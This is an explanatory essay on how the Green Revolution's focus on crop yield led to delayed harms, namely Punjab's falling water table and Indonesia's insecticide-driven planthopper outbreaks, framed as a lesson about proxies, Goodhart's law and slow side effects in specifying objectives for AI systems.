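# Delayed harms of maximizing crop yield, and what they teach about specifying objectives for AI

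## Crop yield as a target and how a target can leave things out

The Green Revolution was a rise in harvests across much of Asia and Latin America, and later parts of Africa, that began in the mid-1960s. Plant breeders released new varieties of wheat, rice and maize, and governments and aid agencies supplied the fertilizer, irrigation and credit that farmers needed to grow them. The breeders, governments and agencies judged the work mainly by yield, meaning the harvest from a unit of land in one season, usually in tonnes per hectare. Yields rose greatly. Over the following years and decades, damage that yield does not measure also increased: water tables fell, nitrate seeped towards wells, and insects and weeds became resistant to pesticides.

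People who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems face a similar difficulty. They commonly train a system to raise some number, and that number may leave out things they care about. If what it leaves out changes slowly, the mistake can take years to show. Such mistakes have had sixty years to appear in farming, but not many in AI.

### Why yield became the target

The first reason was fear of famine. Drought across the Indian subcontinent in 1965 and 1966 raised the prospect of a disastrous one, as the Indian crop scientist M. S. Swaminathan recalls in *The Green Revolution*. The American wheat breeder Norman Borlaug (1968) noted in *Wheat Breeding and its Impact on World Food Supply* that many scientists and political leaders were predicting doom for the human race, because population was outrunning food. In his Nobel Peace Prize lecture, *The Green Revolution, Peace, and Humanity* (1970),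 he said that widespread famine in southern Asia had "appeared inevitable only five years ago". The Cold War was another reason. Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021) point out in *Two Blades of Grass* that the threat of agrarian revolution seemed to call for rural development, and that the United States backed rice research while it was being drawn into a war in Indochina.

It was reasonable to want more grain soon. In densely populated Asia, as Borlaug stressed, farmers had little new land to plough, so they had to grow more on each hectare.

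The height of traditional wheat and rice limited their yields, because tall plants topple when heavily fertilized with nitrogen, which agronomists call lodging. In Mexico, where he had worked since the 1940s, Borlaug found that even the best tall wheats never passed 4.5 tonnes per hectare on farmers' fields, because they lodged once farmers applied 80 kilos or more of nitrogen per hectare. His team bred in dwarfing genes from a Japanese wheat, Norin 10. The short plants stayed upright under a heavy head and put more of their growth into grain and less into stalk. A kilo of nitrogen had added about ten kilos of grain on the old varieties; on the new ones, by Borlaug's figures, it added twenty to twenty-five or more.

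Breeders at the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines did much the same for rice with a variety called IR8. William Gaud, head of the US Agency for International Development, praised its short, stiff straw in *The Green Revolution* (Gaud, 1968), the March 1968 speech that gave the Green Revolution its name. He said the new seeds needed far more fertilizer than traditional varieties could absorb. So the seed and the fertilizer spread together. India's use of nitrogen rose from 58,000 tonnes in 1950–51 to 1.2 million in 1969–70.

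Yield was also easy to measure. A farmer can weigh the harvest, divide by the area, and know the yield before the next sowing. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization has published the figures every year since 1961, for 158 crops in all member countries. Output per hectare is informative for a field of wheat harvested all at once but means little for a tree in a back yard, which is partly why Gollin and colleagues dropped fruit and nuts from their main analysis. Measuring the depth of a water table or the carbon in a soil takes boreholes, cores and laboratories, and one season's change is often too small to detect.

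The target also determined what scientists worked on. Because there were few scientists and the need was urgent, the Mexican programme limited research to work relevant to wheat production and discouraged what Borlaug called "irrelevant academic butterflies". It treated milling and baking quality as problems that could wait until the country fed itself.

### What the target delivered

The yield gains were very large, and economists have found a fairly convincing way to measure them. The international research centres released high-yielding wheat in 1965 and rice and maize in 1966, but sorghum and millet only in the early 1980s. Gollin and colleagues used those dates to compare, within each of 90 developing countries, the crops that had new varieties with the crops that did not yet have them. Before a release, yields in the two groups moved together. Ten years after it, the improved crop's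 relative yield was 9% higher, and after forty years it was 75% higher. Using each country's pre-1965 mix of crops and holding land and labour fixed, they estimated that the new varieties had raised food-crop yields by an average of 44% by 2010.

They then tested whether incomes grew more in countries that happened to grow the crops improved early, and found that they did. They estimate that a ten-year delay of the Green Revolution would have reduced developing countries' income per head in 2010 by 17% and cost them about US$83 trillion in total. Infant mortality fell, but fertility also fell, by enough that a delay would have left the developing world with an estimated 223 million more people. The calculation omits environmental damage, as they acknowledge, and some health benefits, so these are gross figures. *Health Impacts of the Green Revolution* (von der Goltz, Dar and colleagues, 2020)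 mentions another analysis, with a comparable design, that did not find a gain in national income.

The evidence on infant deaths is firmer. Von der Goltz and colleagues used mothers' birth histories, covering about 600,000 children born between 1961 and 2000 in 37 countries. They matched each child's village to the crops grown around it and to the national rate at which farmers were adopting new varieties of those crops. Adoption lowered infant mortality by 2.4 to 5.3 percentage points, over a period in which the rate fell from 18% to 8%. *Green Revolution Saved Over 100 Million Infant Lives in Developing World*, UC San Diego's summary of the work, converts this to between three and six million deaths averted a year by 2000. The researchers acknowledge that farm chemicals can harm infants, but their estimate is already net of that harm, at least where the chemicals stayed near the fields.

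Higher yields affect land use in two opposing ways. They can reduce the land needed to grow food, an argument known as the Borlaug hypothesis, but they also make farming more profitable, which encourages farmers to clear more land. Baldos, Cisneros-Pineda and colleagues (2025) simulated both effects on a fine global grid in *Adoption of improved crop varieties limited biodiversity losses, terrestrial carbon emissions*. In their simulation, cropland grew faster in many of the places that adopted the new varieties, while falling crop prices slowed its growth elsewhere. On balance, the varieties spared 16 million hectares between 1961 and 2015, slightly below an earlier estimate of 18 to 27 million. That is modest compared with the 440 million hectares now planted with improved varieties, but it still reduced carbon dioxide emissions from land clearing by about five billion tonnes.

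Gains this large would justify a good deal of damage, so whether yield was the wrong target depends on how much damage maximizing it caused.

### Proxies, side effects and stocks

In 1965, governments wanted, roughly, for people to eat, that year and afterwards. Yield was a proxy for that goal, meaning a measurable quantity that stands in for what someone wants. Some faults in a proxy are easy to fix. The new varieties matured quickly, so farmers could grow two or three crops a year in one field, and Borlaug observed that yields would have to be measured per year instead of per crop. Other faults are harder to see, such as the fact that the weight of a harvest is a poor guide to what the grain contains. Some studies find less zinc in higher-yielding wheats, although *Harvesting more grain zinc of wheat for human health* cautions that those studies did not look carefully at how farmers had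 fertilized the crop.

A side effect is a change that comes from pursuing a target but is not part of it. Raising crop yields changed much else. According to figures from the ecologist David Tilman, repeated in *An assessment of the linkages between GM crop biotechnology and climate change*, world food production doubled over one 35-year period while nitrogen fertilizer use grew to almost seven times its earlier level, irrigated land grew to 1.68 times its earlier area, and cropland grew by only a tenth. Nitrogen that the crop does not take up remains in the environment.

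Many side effects go away on their own. The troublesome ones change a stock, which is anything that builds up or runs down over time, such as a district's groundwater, the nitrogen in soil, or the share of an insect population that a spray can still kill. One season's change is small compared with the total stock, and the crop may not suffer until the stock is nearly gone.

Whether anyone takes account of the stock depends partly on the horizon, or how far ahead consequences count in a decision or a score, which for seasonal yield is one harvest. It also depends on whether the person who decides bears the harm. A harm that falls on someone else is called an externality, and wells are the standard example. Borlaug reported that Indian farmers had sunk about 70,000 private tube-wells in the 1969–70 season and brought 1.4 million hectares under controlled irrigation, and he reasonably counted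 this as an addition to the country's capacity to grow food. But where many wells draw on one aquifer, each owner gets all of the extra harvest and bears only part of the fall in the water. Short horizons and externalities need different remedies, because an impatient farmer may drain a private pond, while even a very patient farmer may drain a shared aquifer, knowing that the neighbours will pump whatever is left.

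Every target leaves out nearly everything, so an omission doesn't by itself make yield a bad target. A target is misspecified if it ranks some of the available options differently from how the people who set it would, all things considered, so an omission matters only when it changes the ranking. Mexican wheat land in 1945 had exhausted soil and yielded 750 kilos per hectare, and it is hard to think of a way to raise that yield that the Mexican government would have regretted. AI researchers have since proved formal results about objectives that leave things out.

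### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once people use it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the mechanisms behind this into four types, using G for the goal and M for the metric that stands in for it. The farming examples below are not from that paper.

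Regressional failure comes from noise in the measure. Suppose a breeder grows a thousand lines of wheat and keeps the one with the biggest harvest. Measured yield M is the line's true merit G plus luck, such as being planted in a damp corner of the field. The winner probably had both high merit and good luck, so next year it will yield less than its first harvest suggested. If merit and luck vary equally and both follow a bell curve, the best estimate for a line that measured 1 tonne above average is that its true merit is 0.5 tonnes above average. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this failure as unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is fairly harmless, since the breeder still ends up with better wheat than before.

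In the extremal kind, selection pushes a system into a region where the relationship between M and G no longer holds. Suppose an advisory service in Mexico in 1950 had judged its officers by how much nitrogen farmers spread, because fertilized fields gave more grain. At low doses, more nitrogen would have meant a larger harvest. But the tall wheats began to fall over as doses approached 80 kilos per hectare, and an officer who kept urging farmers to spread more would have raised the score without improving the harvest.

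Causal failure happens when the person in charge intervenes on the path that linked the goal to the metric. On unfertilized land, a heavy crop is good evidence of fertile soil because the soil feeds the plant. Fertilizer feeds the plant directly, so once it is applied, the size of the harvest no longer shows the condition of the soil. In the Bajío region of Mexico, Borlaug recorded plots on the same poor soil that yielded 180 kilos per hectare without fertilizer and 4,200 with the best treatment.

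Adversarial failure requires people other than whoever sets the target. If a ministry promotes district officers on average yield, an officer can persuade farmers to leave their worst land unsown, which raises the average but reduces the amount of food the district grows. Manheim and Garrabrant call the failure a cobra effect when the regulator's own reward creates the problem. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people started breeding them.

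Overpumping fits the extremal type best, because growing more grain depletes groundwater only once a farm pumps more than rain replaces. But in Manheim and Garrabrant's simple models, the metric M and the goal G both depend on the state of the world at a single moment. The models therefore leave out delay, which is most of the difficulty with slow harms.

### Two ways to farm one field

Suppose a field has 100 units of water stored beneath it, and rain adds 4 units a year. Policy A grows a crop that uses 8 units a year and yields 10 tonnes a year. The store falls by 4 units a year and is empty after 25 years. From then on, the crop gets only the 4 units from rain, and its yield halves to 5 tonnes a year. Policy B grows a different crop that uses only 4 units a year and yields 8 tonnes a year indefinitely.

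A is better by seasonal yield for the first 25 harvests and builds a lead of 50 tonnes. After that, it produces 3 tonnes a year less than B. Over T years, with T above 25, A produces 250 + 5(T − 25) tonnes and B produces 8T. The two totals are equal at T ≈ 41.7, so B's running total passes A's in year 42.

To compare them over an unlimited future one needs a discount rate, the yearly rate at which later benefits and costs get less weight. At 5%, a tonne of grain 25 years away counts as 0.30 tonnes now; at 3% it counts as 0.48. With a discount rate r, and harvests at the end of each year, A's advantage over B comes to

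[2 − 5/(1 + r)^25] / r

tonnes in present value. This is zero when (1 + r)^25 = 2.5, which gives r of about 3.7%. Below that rate B is the better policy, and above it A is.

| How the harvests count | Policy A (tonnes) | Policy B (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| One season | 10 | 8 |
| 25 years, no discounting | 250 | 200 |
| 42 years, no discounting | 335 | 336 |
| 100 years, no discounting | 625 | 800 |
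| Unlimited future at 3% | 254 | 267 |
| Unlimited future at 5% | 170 | 160 |

Another way to account for the future is to keep the one-season score but subtract a value, which economists call a shadow price, for each unit of water the store loses. If a unit is worth p tonnes, A scores 10 − 4p and B scores 8. B then scores higher in the first season whenever p is above 0.5, so the comparison doesn't have to extend to year 26.

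Such a price can be calculated from the extra harvest that one more unit in the store would allow. That unit would let A run for another quarter of a season at 10 tonnes instead of 5, a gain of 1.25 tonnes about 26 years from now. The gain is worth 0.58 tonnes today if discounted at 3%, and 0.35 if discounted at 5%. The price is therefore above 0.5 at the lower rate and below it at the higher one, as expected. Setting the stock price still requires deciding how much the future matters, but it turns that decision into a number that a farmer or a ministry can use this year.

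The example makes the questionable assumption that a farmer can't change policies after choosing one. A farmer who could follow A for 24 years and then switch to B would do better than one who followed either policy throughout, and it would be foolish for such a farmer to leave the water in the ground. Overdrawing does lasting harm when switching is difficult, for example because the farm has bought machinery for one crop, the government buys only that crop, or the aquifer has turned salty.

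Choosing A is not a mistake for someone who discounts at 5%. A family facing famine in 1966 had good reason to weigh that year's harvest more heavily than one in 1991. An outsider who calls that choice short-sighted disagrees with the family about values and may agree about the facts. It is less clear that the person choosing is entitled to set the discount rate alone when other people will be farming the field in year 26.

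But choosing A after weighing the water is different from choosing it on seasonal yield alone. Suppose the field gave nothing after year 25. B would then be better at any discount rate below about 6.6%, including the 5% that favoured A before. The one-season score would still put A first, 10 against 8, however bad the later years were, so when A is the better choice, the score is right only by luck.

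The delay makes this hard to notice. For 25 years, each harvest under policy A looks like further evidence in its favour, although measurements would show the water level falling from the first year. Wheat rust, a fungal disease, cuts the harvest in the season it strikes, so the damage shows up in yield straight away. At least six new races of stem rust appeared in Mexico over 25 years, and most new wheat varieties lasted five years or less in farmers' fields before they had to be replaced. Borlaug's programme, working under the same yield target, bred replacements in time to avoid severe losses.

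## Punjab: grain procurement and the falling water table

Punjab, in north-west India, was among the first places to grow the new wheat and rice on a large scale. According to state figures in *Trade and Sustainability Challenges in India* (Sonker and Kallummal, 2025), its average wheat yield rose from 0.9 tonnes per hectare in 1966–67 to 4.7 in 2022–23, and its rice yield rose from 1.2 to 4.3. Since the early 1970s the water table has fallen by more than ten metres. Punjab's farmers have in effect chosen the thirsty crop from the two-policy example, except that they share the groundwater and the government pays much of the cost of pumping it.

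### From grain purchases to deeper wells

The Indian government announces a minimum support price for each main crop, and its agencies buy all the wheat and rice that farmers bring, a practice called procurement. Most Indian farmers never take part. *The Dilemma of Agricultural Price Policy Reforms* (Kishore, Birthal and Srivastava, 2025) found that only 15% of Indian farmers who sell rice sell it to the government. *When the remedy is worse than the disease* (Kishore and Ringler, 2022) reports that farmers in Punjab sold the government 92% of their rice and 72% of their wheat in 2019–20. Other crops have support prices too, but the agencies seldom buy them, so a Punjabi farmer who plants maize takes a price risk that a rice farmer avoids.

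Cheap electricity made it possible to grow rice in Punjab. The state at first metered electric pumps and charged by the unit, then switched to a flat charge, and in 1997 made power for farming free (Sarkar and Das, 2014, *Groundwater Irrigation-Electricity-Crop Diversification Nexus in Punjab*). Under a flat charge or no charge, an extra hour of pumping costs the farmer nothing. Irrigated area grew by 18% in the two years after 1997. In neighbouring Haryana, which kept a flat charge, the water table fell 0.86 metres less over a decade, according to Kishore and Ringler. Haryana also grows less rice, so free power may not explain the whole difference.

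Rice covered 7% of Punjab's cropped area in 1970–71 and 40% by 2019–20, displacing maize, pulses and oilseeds. The state gets about 534 millimetres of rain a year, less than half the national average. Until 2009, farmers generally moved rice seedlings into the fields in May, the hottest time of year, and kept the fields wet with groundwater until the monsoon arrived in early July. Sonker and Kallummal quote an official estimate that growing a kilo of rice took 5,337 litres of water in Punjab and 2,605 in rainier West Bengal.

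Punjab also has canals, but tube wells, unlike canals, supply water on demand. The area irrigated by government canals fell from 1.66 million hectares in 1990 to 0.96 million a decade later. A farmer who switches from canal water to a tube well takes more water out of the aquifer and may also reduce its recharge, about 72% of which comes from canal irrigation and 28% from rain.

As shallow wells ran dry, farmers replaced their pumps with submersible ones, which work deep in the well and cost around 180,000 rupees each. Because farm power was free, the state paid most of the rising cost of lifting water, which would normally have discouraged farmers from pumping so much. Its yearly subsidy for farm electricity rose from 9 billion rupees in 1996–97 to 83 billion in 2020–21.

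### What wells and satellites recorded

The average depth to water in Punjab was 4.8 metres in 1973 and 14.6 metres in 2016, according to India Water Portal's *Impact of agricultural subsidies on groundwater stress in India*, which summarizes a 2024 paper by Chatterjee and colleagues. *Regulation and Policy Response to Groundwater Preservation in India* (Kishore, Roy and colleagues, 2024) gives depths of 9.3 metres in 2000–01, 12.1 in 2009–10 and 18.1 in 2018–19. The two series aren't fully consistent, but the second implies that the fall sped up from about 0.3 metres a year in the 2000s to about 0.7 in the 2010s. The water is now more than 21 metres down, the soil and water scientist Samanpreet Kaur Baweja told NDTV for *Punjab's Farmers Dig Deeper As Groundwater Levels Keep Falling*, and in the worst districts, Sangrur and Barnala, it falls by over a metre a year.

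Officials also compare each year's pumping in each block, a subdivision of a district, with the amount of water that recharge makes available there. They call a block over-exploited if pumping exceeds that amount. The figures below for years up to 2024 come from Sonker and Kallummal. The 2025 figures are from the Central Ground Water Board, as quoted to NDTV by an economist at Punjab Agricultural University. The latest figures are from a state committee, as reported in Down To Earth's *Punjab's groundwater crisis*.

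| Assessment | Over-exploited blocks | Pumping as a share of available water |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 53 of 118 (45%) | – |
| 1995 | 62 of 118 (53%) | – |
| 2011 | 110 of 138 (80%) | – |
| 2023 | 117 of 153 (76%) | 164% |
| 2024 | 115 of 153 (75%) | 157% |
| 2025 | 111 of 153 (73%) | 156% |
| 2025–26 | 110 of 153 (72%) | 152% |

For India as a whole, the 2025 figure was 61%, according to Vikaspedia's *Dynamic Ground Water Resource Assessment Report for the Country for 2025*.

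NASA's GRACE mission flew two satellites about 220 kilometres apart and tracked tiny changes in the distance between them. When the pair approaches a region with more mass, gravity pulls the leading satellite forward first, and the gap widens slightly. Monthly measurements show where mass has been gained or lost. In *Satellite-based estimates of groundwater depletion in India*, Rodell, Velicogna and Famiglietti (2009) estimated the change in groundwater in Rajasthan, Punjab and Haryana by subtracting a model's estimate of the change in soil moisture from the change in mass. They also checked lakes, reservoirs, vegetation and Himalayan glaciers, and found nothing unusual.

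The remainder was groundwater, which shrank by 4.0 ± 1.0 centimetres of water a year. Because water fills only part of the ground, the water table itself fell by about 33 centimetres a year. The three states lost 109 cubic kilometres of groundwater between 2002 and 2008, which NASA (2009) compared to three times the capacity of Lake Mead, the largest reservoir in the United States. Rainfall was slightly above normal in those years, so drought was not the cause. Another satellite study, *Dwindling groundwater resources in northern India, from satellite gravity observations* (2009), put the loss over a larger region at 54 ± 9 cubic kilometres a year.

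Well records had already suggested that farmers were pumping out more groundwater than was naturally replaced, but the wells were scattered, the records were incomplete, and there was no regional estimate of the rate of depletion. The satellites provided one that did not depend on anyone's reporting. They could not show how much water was left, as Rodell acknowledged, and their measurements average over areas much larger than a block. They also came late, since nearly half of Punjab's blocks were already over-exploited in 1984.

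### How much of the fall is due to rice purchases

Chatterjee and colleagues, in the study that India Water Portal summarizes, used records from 1981 onwards to track the effect of procurement over several years. When the government doubled its rice purchases, farmers planted 25% more rice the next year, and the water table kept responding for at least six years. Purchases grew by 3% a year between 1981 and 2015. The researchers estimate that this growth deepened the water table by 50 to 65% over the 34 years, which is at least half of the total decline. In placebo tests, they looked for an effect where none should exist and found none.

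Kishore, Birthal and Srivastava compared 17 districts of Punjab from 1997 to 2019, controlling for fixed differences between districts and for rainfall and canal irrigation. A 1% increase in rice procurement was associated with 0.38% more land under rice and a water table about 0.62% deeper. The same increase in wheat procurement was associated with only 0.08% more land under wheat, but a water table 0.67% deeper. So little extra wheat seems unlikely to have lowered the water table as much as the extra rice did. Something else that grew along with procurement, perhaps the number and power of pumps, may explain part of both results.

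Kishore and Ringler quote a third estimate, of 63% over two decades. Procurement therefore probably accounts for half of the decline or somewhat more, but its share overlaps with that of free electricity. Few farmers could have grown rice for the government to buy without cheap pumping, and they would have had less use for the water without a guaranteed buyer. Removing either policy might therefore have prevented much of the same damage.

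### Productivity after counting inputs and damage

Economists use total factor productivity to measure how efficiently a farm turns inputs such as fertilizer, water, labour and machinery into grain. If a farm doubles its harvest by doubling all of these inputs, its yield doubles but its productivity stays the same. Productivity growth is the growth of output minus the growth of all inputs, each weighted by its share of costs. If output grows by 6% and inputs by a weighted average of 5%, productivity grows by about 1%.

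Rinku Murgai, Mubarik Ali and Derek Byerlee (2001) made this calculation for the Indian and Pakistani Punjabs in *Productivity Growth and Sustainability in Post-Green Revolution Agriculture*. They found that extra inputs accounted for most of the growth in output in both. Yields and output rose much faster in the Indian Punjab, but productivity rose only slightly faster. Productivity grew most slowly in the first years of the Green Revolution and in the areas that alternated wheat with rice. Some of the reasons are harmless: farmers needed time to learn the new methods, new wells and machines took years to pay off, and the standard index tends to understate progress in such a period.

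They also estimated that in Pakistan's Punjab, worsening soil and water quality cancelled about a third of the productivity gains from better technology, education and infrastructure. Yields kept rising because the gains were larger than the losses, so the yield figures did not show the size of either.

The one-third figure does not apply to India, where the main concern is the quantity of water. A productivity index weights inputs by their cost, and groundwater itself has no price. The index would reflect the falling water table only through spending on wells and power, unless someone added a price for the depleted groundwater.

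### The warnings, and why the policy held

In 1985 the Punjab government appointed a committee under the economist S. S. Johl, which reported the following year. It recommended moving at least 20% of the land under rice and wheat to other crops, with the national government granting 12.8 billion rupees to help farmers switch. The committee accepted that farmers needed subsidized power, but wanted the price of power to reflect at least partly how scarce water was, which would have worked much like a price on the groundwater itself. The Punjab government carried out neither recommendation, and in 1997 it made power free for farmers.

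Johl led a second committee in 2002. It proposed paying farmers 12,500 rupees per hectare to stop growing rice on a million hectares, and the programme that followed achieved about a quarter of that area. In 2013 another committee aimed to take 1.2 million hectares out of rice. Sarkar and Das note that the state approved 25,000 new tube-well connections the same year.

Farmers had good reason to resist, because rice gave them a higher and steadier income than almost any other field crop. They had also organized to defend that income. In the early 1980s the Bharatiya Kisan Union, a farmers' union, urged its members not to pay their electricity bills, and in 1984 the government cut connection charges and postponed collection. Before the 1997 state election the chief minister promised free power to farmers with less than two hectares. She lost, and the new government gave free power to all farmers.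 The state withdrew it in 2002, but by 2008–09 the state's subsidy bill was nearly twice what it had been before the withdrawal.

The national government needed the grain for its food-distribution system. Punjab supplies 47% of the wheat and 21% of the rice in the national stock, according to a politician's figures in The Tribune. In 2020 the government passed three laws to open up farm markets. Farmers feared the laws would end the support prices, and after long protests the government repealed them in November 2021. The protesters came overwhelmingly from the region that had gained most from the old policies, AP reported in *India's deepening water crisis at the heart of farm protests*.

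The original reason for the policy had meanwhile weakened. India now grows over 30% more rice and wheat than it consumes, according to India Water Portal. The purchases also favour larger farms, since those above four hectares grow 19% of India's rice but supply 35% of what the government buys. By the time of the first Johl report, the state had measurements of the damage and a sensible remedy. But it had no way to make the change worthwhile for farmers who would lose income at once, while the benefit of higher water tables would come later and go partly to others.

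### The 2009 planting laws

Because politicians would not change prices, Punjab and Haryana instead passed nearly identical laws in 2009 to delay rice planting until closer to the monsoon. The delay was meant to reduce evaporation from flooded fields in the early summer heat. Punjab banned sowing rice nurseries before 10 May and transplanting before 10 June. Officials could fine offenders 10,000 rupees per hectare, cut off their electricity, or destroy the crop at their expense.

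According to one forecast, the Punjab law could prevent about 30 centimetres of decline in the water table if everyone obeyed it and changed nothing else. Later studies produced conflicting results. Kishore, Roy and colleagues review one that found a further decline in districts with a lot of rice, one that found an improvement, and one that found an improvement followed by a decline. They argue that comparing districts by their rice area is unreliable because the law may have changed how much rice farmers planted.

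In their own analysis of both states, Kishore and Ringler found that over-extraction continued at an average of 988 cubic metres per hectare and that the water table kept falling by more than half a metre a year. They suggest that farmers offset the law by planting more rice, drilling more wells and installing stronger pumps. They also conclude that the law had little effect on groundwater, though the continuing decline alone doesn't prove this, since the water table might have fallen faster without the law. The law regulated the planting date as a proxy for the volume pumped, and left farmers free to pump as much as they liked after that date.

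Because the law made farmers plant rice later, they also harvested it later and had less time to clear the straw before sowing wheat. Burning is the quickest way to clear it, so the fires came later in the autumn and closer together, in weeks when cooler, stiller air keeps smoke near the ground. Kishore and Ringler report that burning increased after the law, and that the smoke causes respiratory disease, particularly in children under five. They cite an estimate that burning in Punjab, Haryana and Delhi led to the loss of 14.9 million years of healthy life over five years. That estimate appears to cover all the burning, not just the burning the law added, but it suggests how much harm even a modest increase could do.

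Punjab later tried to ease the problem by paying farmers to sow rice seed directly in the field, which can save water. It also let these farmers sow earlier. Earlier sowing gives them more time to deal with the straw, but it again exposes the fields to the dry heat that the 2009 law was meant to avoid.

A scheme that Punjab began in 2018 comes closer to rewarding farmers for saving groundwater. It gives each farmer a quota of electricity and pays 4 rupees for every unit left unused, so pumping has a cost again even though the power is still free. In a pilot that combined such payments with eight hours of daytime supply, farmers cut their electricity use and irrigation hours by between 7.5% and 30% without losing any rice yield. An earlier pilot in Gujarat, another Indian state, showed no savings, so whether such payments work evidently depends on the details.

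### Would managing the water have gained much?

A well-known result in economics suggests that the loss from uncontrolled pumping may be small. *Competition versus Optimal Control in Groundwater Pumping* (Micha Gisser and David Sánchez, 1980) compared unrestricted pumping with the best possible management in the Pecos basin in New Mexico, and found that for a large aquifer the difference was too small to matter in practice. As the water table falls, pumping becomes more expensive and farmers pump less, until they take only what recharge replaces. A manager would limit pumping sooner and keep the water somewhat higher, but in a large aquifer one year's restraint hardly changes the depth, and the savings come so late that discounting shrinks them.

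In a simple model, the first unit of water pumped in a year is worth 100 rupees to farmers, and each further unit is worth 1 rupee less. Recharge adds 40 units a year. The water starts near the surface, and every 100 units taken beyond recharge add 1 rupee to the cost of lifting a unit. Farmers without restrictions pump until the next unit is worth only what it costs to lift. They pump 100 units a year at first and gradually fewer, approaching 40. At a discount rate of 5%, the best plan starts at 84 units a year and also approaches 40.

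| Large aquifer, 5% discount rate | Pumping at the start (units a year) | Present value (rupees) |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan | 84 | 83,700 |
| Unrestricted, farmers pay for lifting | 100 | 81,700 |
| Unrestricted, free power | 100 | 76,000 |

When farmers pay for power, the best plan is worth only 2.5% more than unrestricted pumping. It also starts by pumping twice as much water as recharge replaces, so a falling water table does not by itself prove waste. But this gain depends heavily on the size of the aquifer. If the aquifer were a fifth as large, so that pumping costs rose five times as fast, the best plan would be worth 26% more than unrestricted pumping.

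This result also depends on farmers paying for the power. In Punjab they don't, so the rising cost of pumping gives them no reason to cut back. In the example, they would go on pumping 100 units every year while taxpayers covered the growing cost of lifting the water. The gain from the best plan is then about 10%, four times as large as before, with the same aquifer.

Gisser and Sánchez also assumed that farmers' demand for water stays fixed, that the aquifer has a single water level, like a bathtub, and that the only harm from deeper water is the higher cost of lifting it. None of these assumptions holds in Punjab. Support prices raised the demand for water, and small farmers often can't afford the deeper wells that their larger neighbours drill. Scientists interviewed by NDTV said that in the south-west, heavy pumping has made groundwater saltier and deep wells often bring up more fluoride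 and uranium. These harms make managing groundwater more valuable than the simple model implies, but the evidence here is too thin to estimate how much more.

### Serious but not alarming?

Sonker and Kallummal accept that subsidies have depleted Punjab's groundwater, but call the situation "serious but not alarming" and think the state should keep growing rice. They note that pumping fell from 172% of available water in 2015 to 157% in 2024, and that 14 districts improved in 2024. They also cite figures showing that other crops would save little water. Wheat and rice together lose 1,030 millimetres of water a year to the air, against 1,065 for wheat and cotton and 1,600 for sugar cane.

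Their measure of crop water use is fair, because much of the water that seeps through a flooded rice field returns to the aquifer, and only evaporated water is lost. Estimates of thousands of litres per kilo of rice can therefore exaggerate the damage. But the comparison leaves out wheat followed by maize, the rotation that Punjab grew before rice and that the Johl committees recommended. They also show that no other crop matches the profits from rice and wheat, and conclude that switching isn't feasible. By their own account, though, support prices and subsidies create much of that advantage. The difference in profits therefore explains why farmers don't switch under present policy, but it doesn't show whether the policy's benefits justify the water used.

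The most dramatic forecasts deserve skepticism. Baweja told NDTV that the Central Ground Water Board expects Punjab to exhaust its aquifer down to 300 metres by 2039. But the water table is at about 21 metres and falling by half a metre a year. At that rate it would take more than 500 years to reach 300 metres, and even the worst districts would need well over 200. Long before then, the more likely harms are more expensive wells, worse water and farms that only richer families can afford to irrigate.

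Pumping at 157% of the available water still drains the aquifer, only more slowly than at 172%. The percentage fell between the 2025 and 2025–26 assessments because the estimate of available water rose from 16.80 to 17.29 billion cubic metres. Farmers and other users pumped slightly more, 26.32 billion cubic metres compared with 26.27 billion. The state credits better access to canal water for the recent progress, and canals do help to refill the aquifer, but pumping still exceeds the available amount by about 9 billion cubic metres a year.

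## Indonesia: insecticides and the brown planthopper

Intensive rice farming in Indonesia caused a harm that destroyed crops within a season, whereas Punjab's wheat and rice yields kept rising while its water table fell. From the late 1960s, the Indonesian government promoted insecticides to protect the new rice varieties. The sprays killed the spiders and other predators that ate the brown planthopper, a sap-sucking insect about three millimetres long, and the planthopper became a major pest. The government eventually reversed the policy.

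### Insecticide in the package

Indonesia's rice programme, called BIMAS ("mass guidance"), gave farmers credit, seed, fertilizer and insecticide. Average yields rose from 2 to 4.5 tonnes per hectare during the 1970s and 1980s, and in 1984 the country, once the world's largest rice importer, grew enough rice to meet its own needs. Craig Thorburn (2015) describes this history in *The Rise and Demise of Integrated Pest Management in Rice in Indonesia*. The programme required farmers who bought seed on credit to take the insecticide too, and told them to spray on fixed dates, whether or not they had seen pests. By the mid-1980s the government was spending over US$150 million a year on pesticide subsidies, which covered 85% of the price of insecticide.

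The programme set targets for the use of seed and other inputs, so in practice it treated input use as a proxy for yield. This was reasonable for fertilizer, since doubling or trebling the nitrogen produced much more rice. But Thorburn reports that a growing body of research has found no measurable gain in yield from using more insecticide. No one could have seen this from national harvests, because better seed, fertilizer and irrigation were raising them at the same time.

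### Why spraying led to more planthoppers

An unsprayed tropical rice field contains hundreds of animal species, many of them predators. Early in the season, before pests become common, the predators live on insects that feed on plankton and rotting plants, so many predators are already there to eat the planthoppers when they arrive. An early spray kills the predators before they can do this. Thorburn's account of these early-season predators draws on ecological research, including a 1996 paper by Settle and colleagues on predators and their alternative prey.

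The sprays also miss the planthopper's eggs, which the female lays inside the leaf sheath. A small predatory bug can find them by tapping the stems with its antennae, but insecticide kills the bug. A female lays 200 to 400 eggs, and a generation takes only 22 days.

Peter Kenmore, who worked on rice pests for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), had measured the effect in sprayed and unsprayed fields. He summarized the results in *How Rice Farmers Clean Up the Environment, Conserve Biodiversity, Raise More Food* (Kenmore, 1991). In one comparison, 12% of planthopper eggs survived in the unsprayed field and 70% in the sprayed one. The survival rate of young insects was slightly lower in the sprayed field, 20% against 28%, but 13% of the planthoppers there still lived long enough to reproduce, compared with 1.9% in the unsprayed field.

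That is a sevenfold difference in one generation. If it persisted for three generations, which fit easily into one rice crop, the sprayed field would have about 343 (7 × 7 × 7) times as many planthoppers as an unsprayed one. Kenmore found densities hundreds of times higher within a single crop. In unsprayed fields, predators reduced the population without any loss of yield, even after more than 1,000 breeding adults per square metre had flown in.

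Fertilizer seems a weaker explanation than insecticide, although planthoppers thrive on well-fed plants. A 1991 trial on farms in Vietnam's Mekong Delta compared three treatments: normal fertilizer, extra fertilizer, and normal fertilizer with insecticide. Planthoppers laid many eggs in the field with extra fertilizer, but predators ate them. Only the field with insecticide had a serious outbreak, and its spiders almost disappeared.

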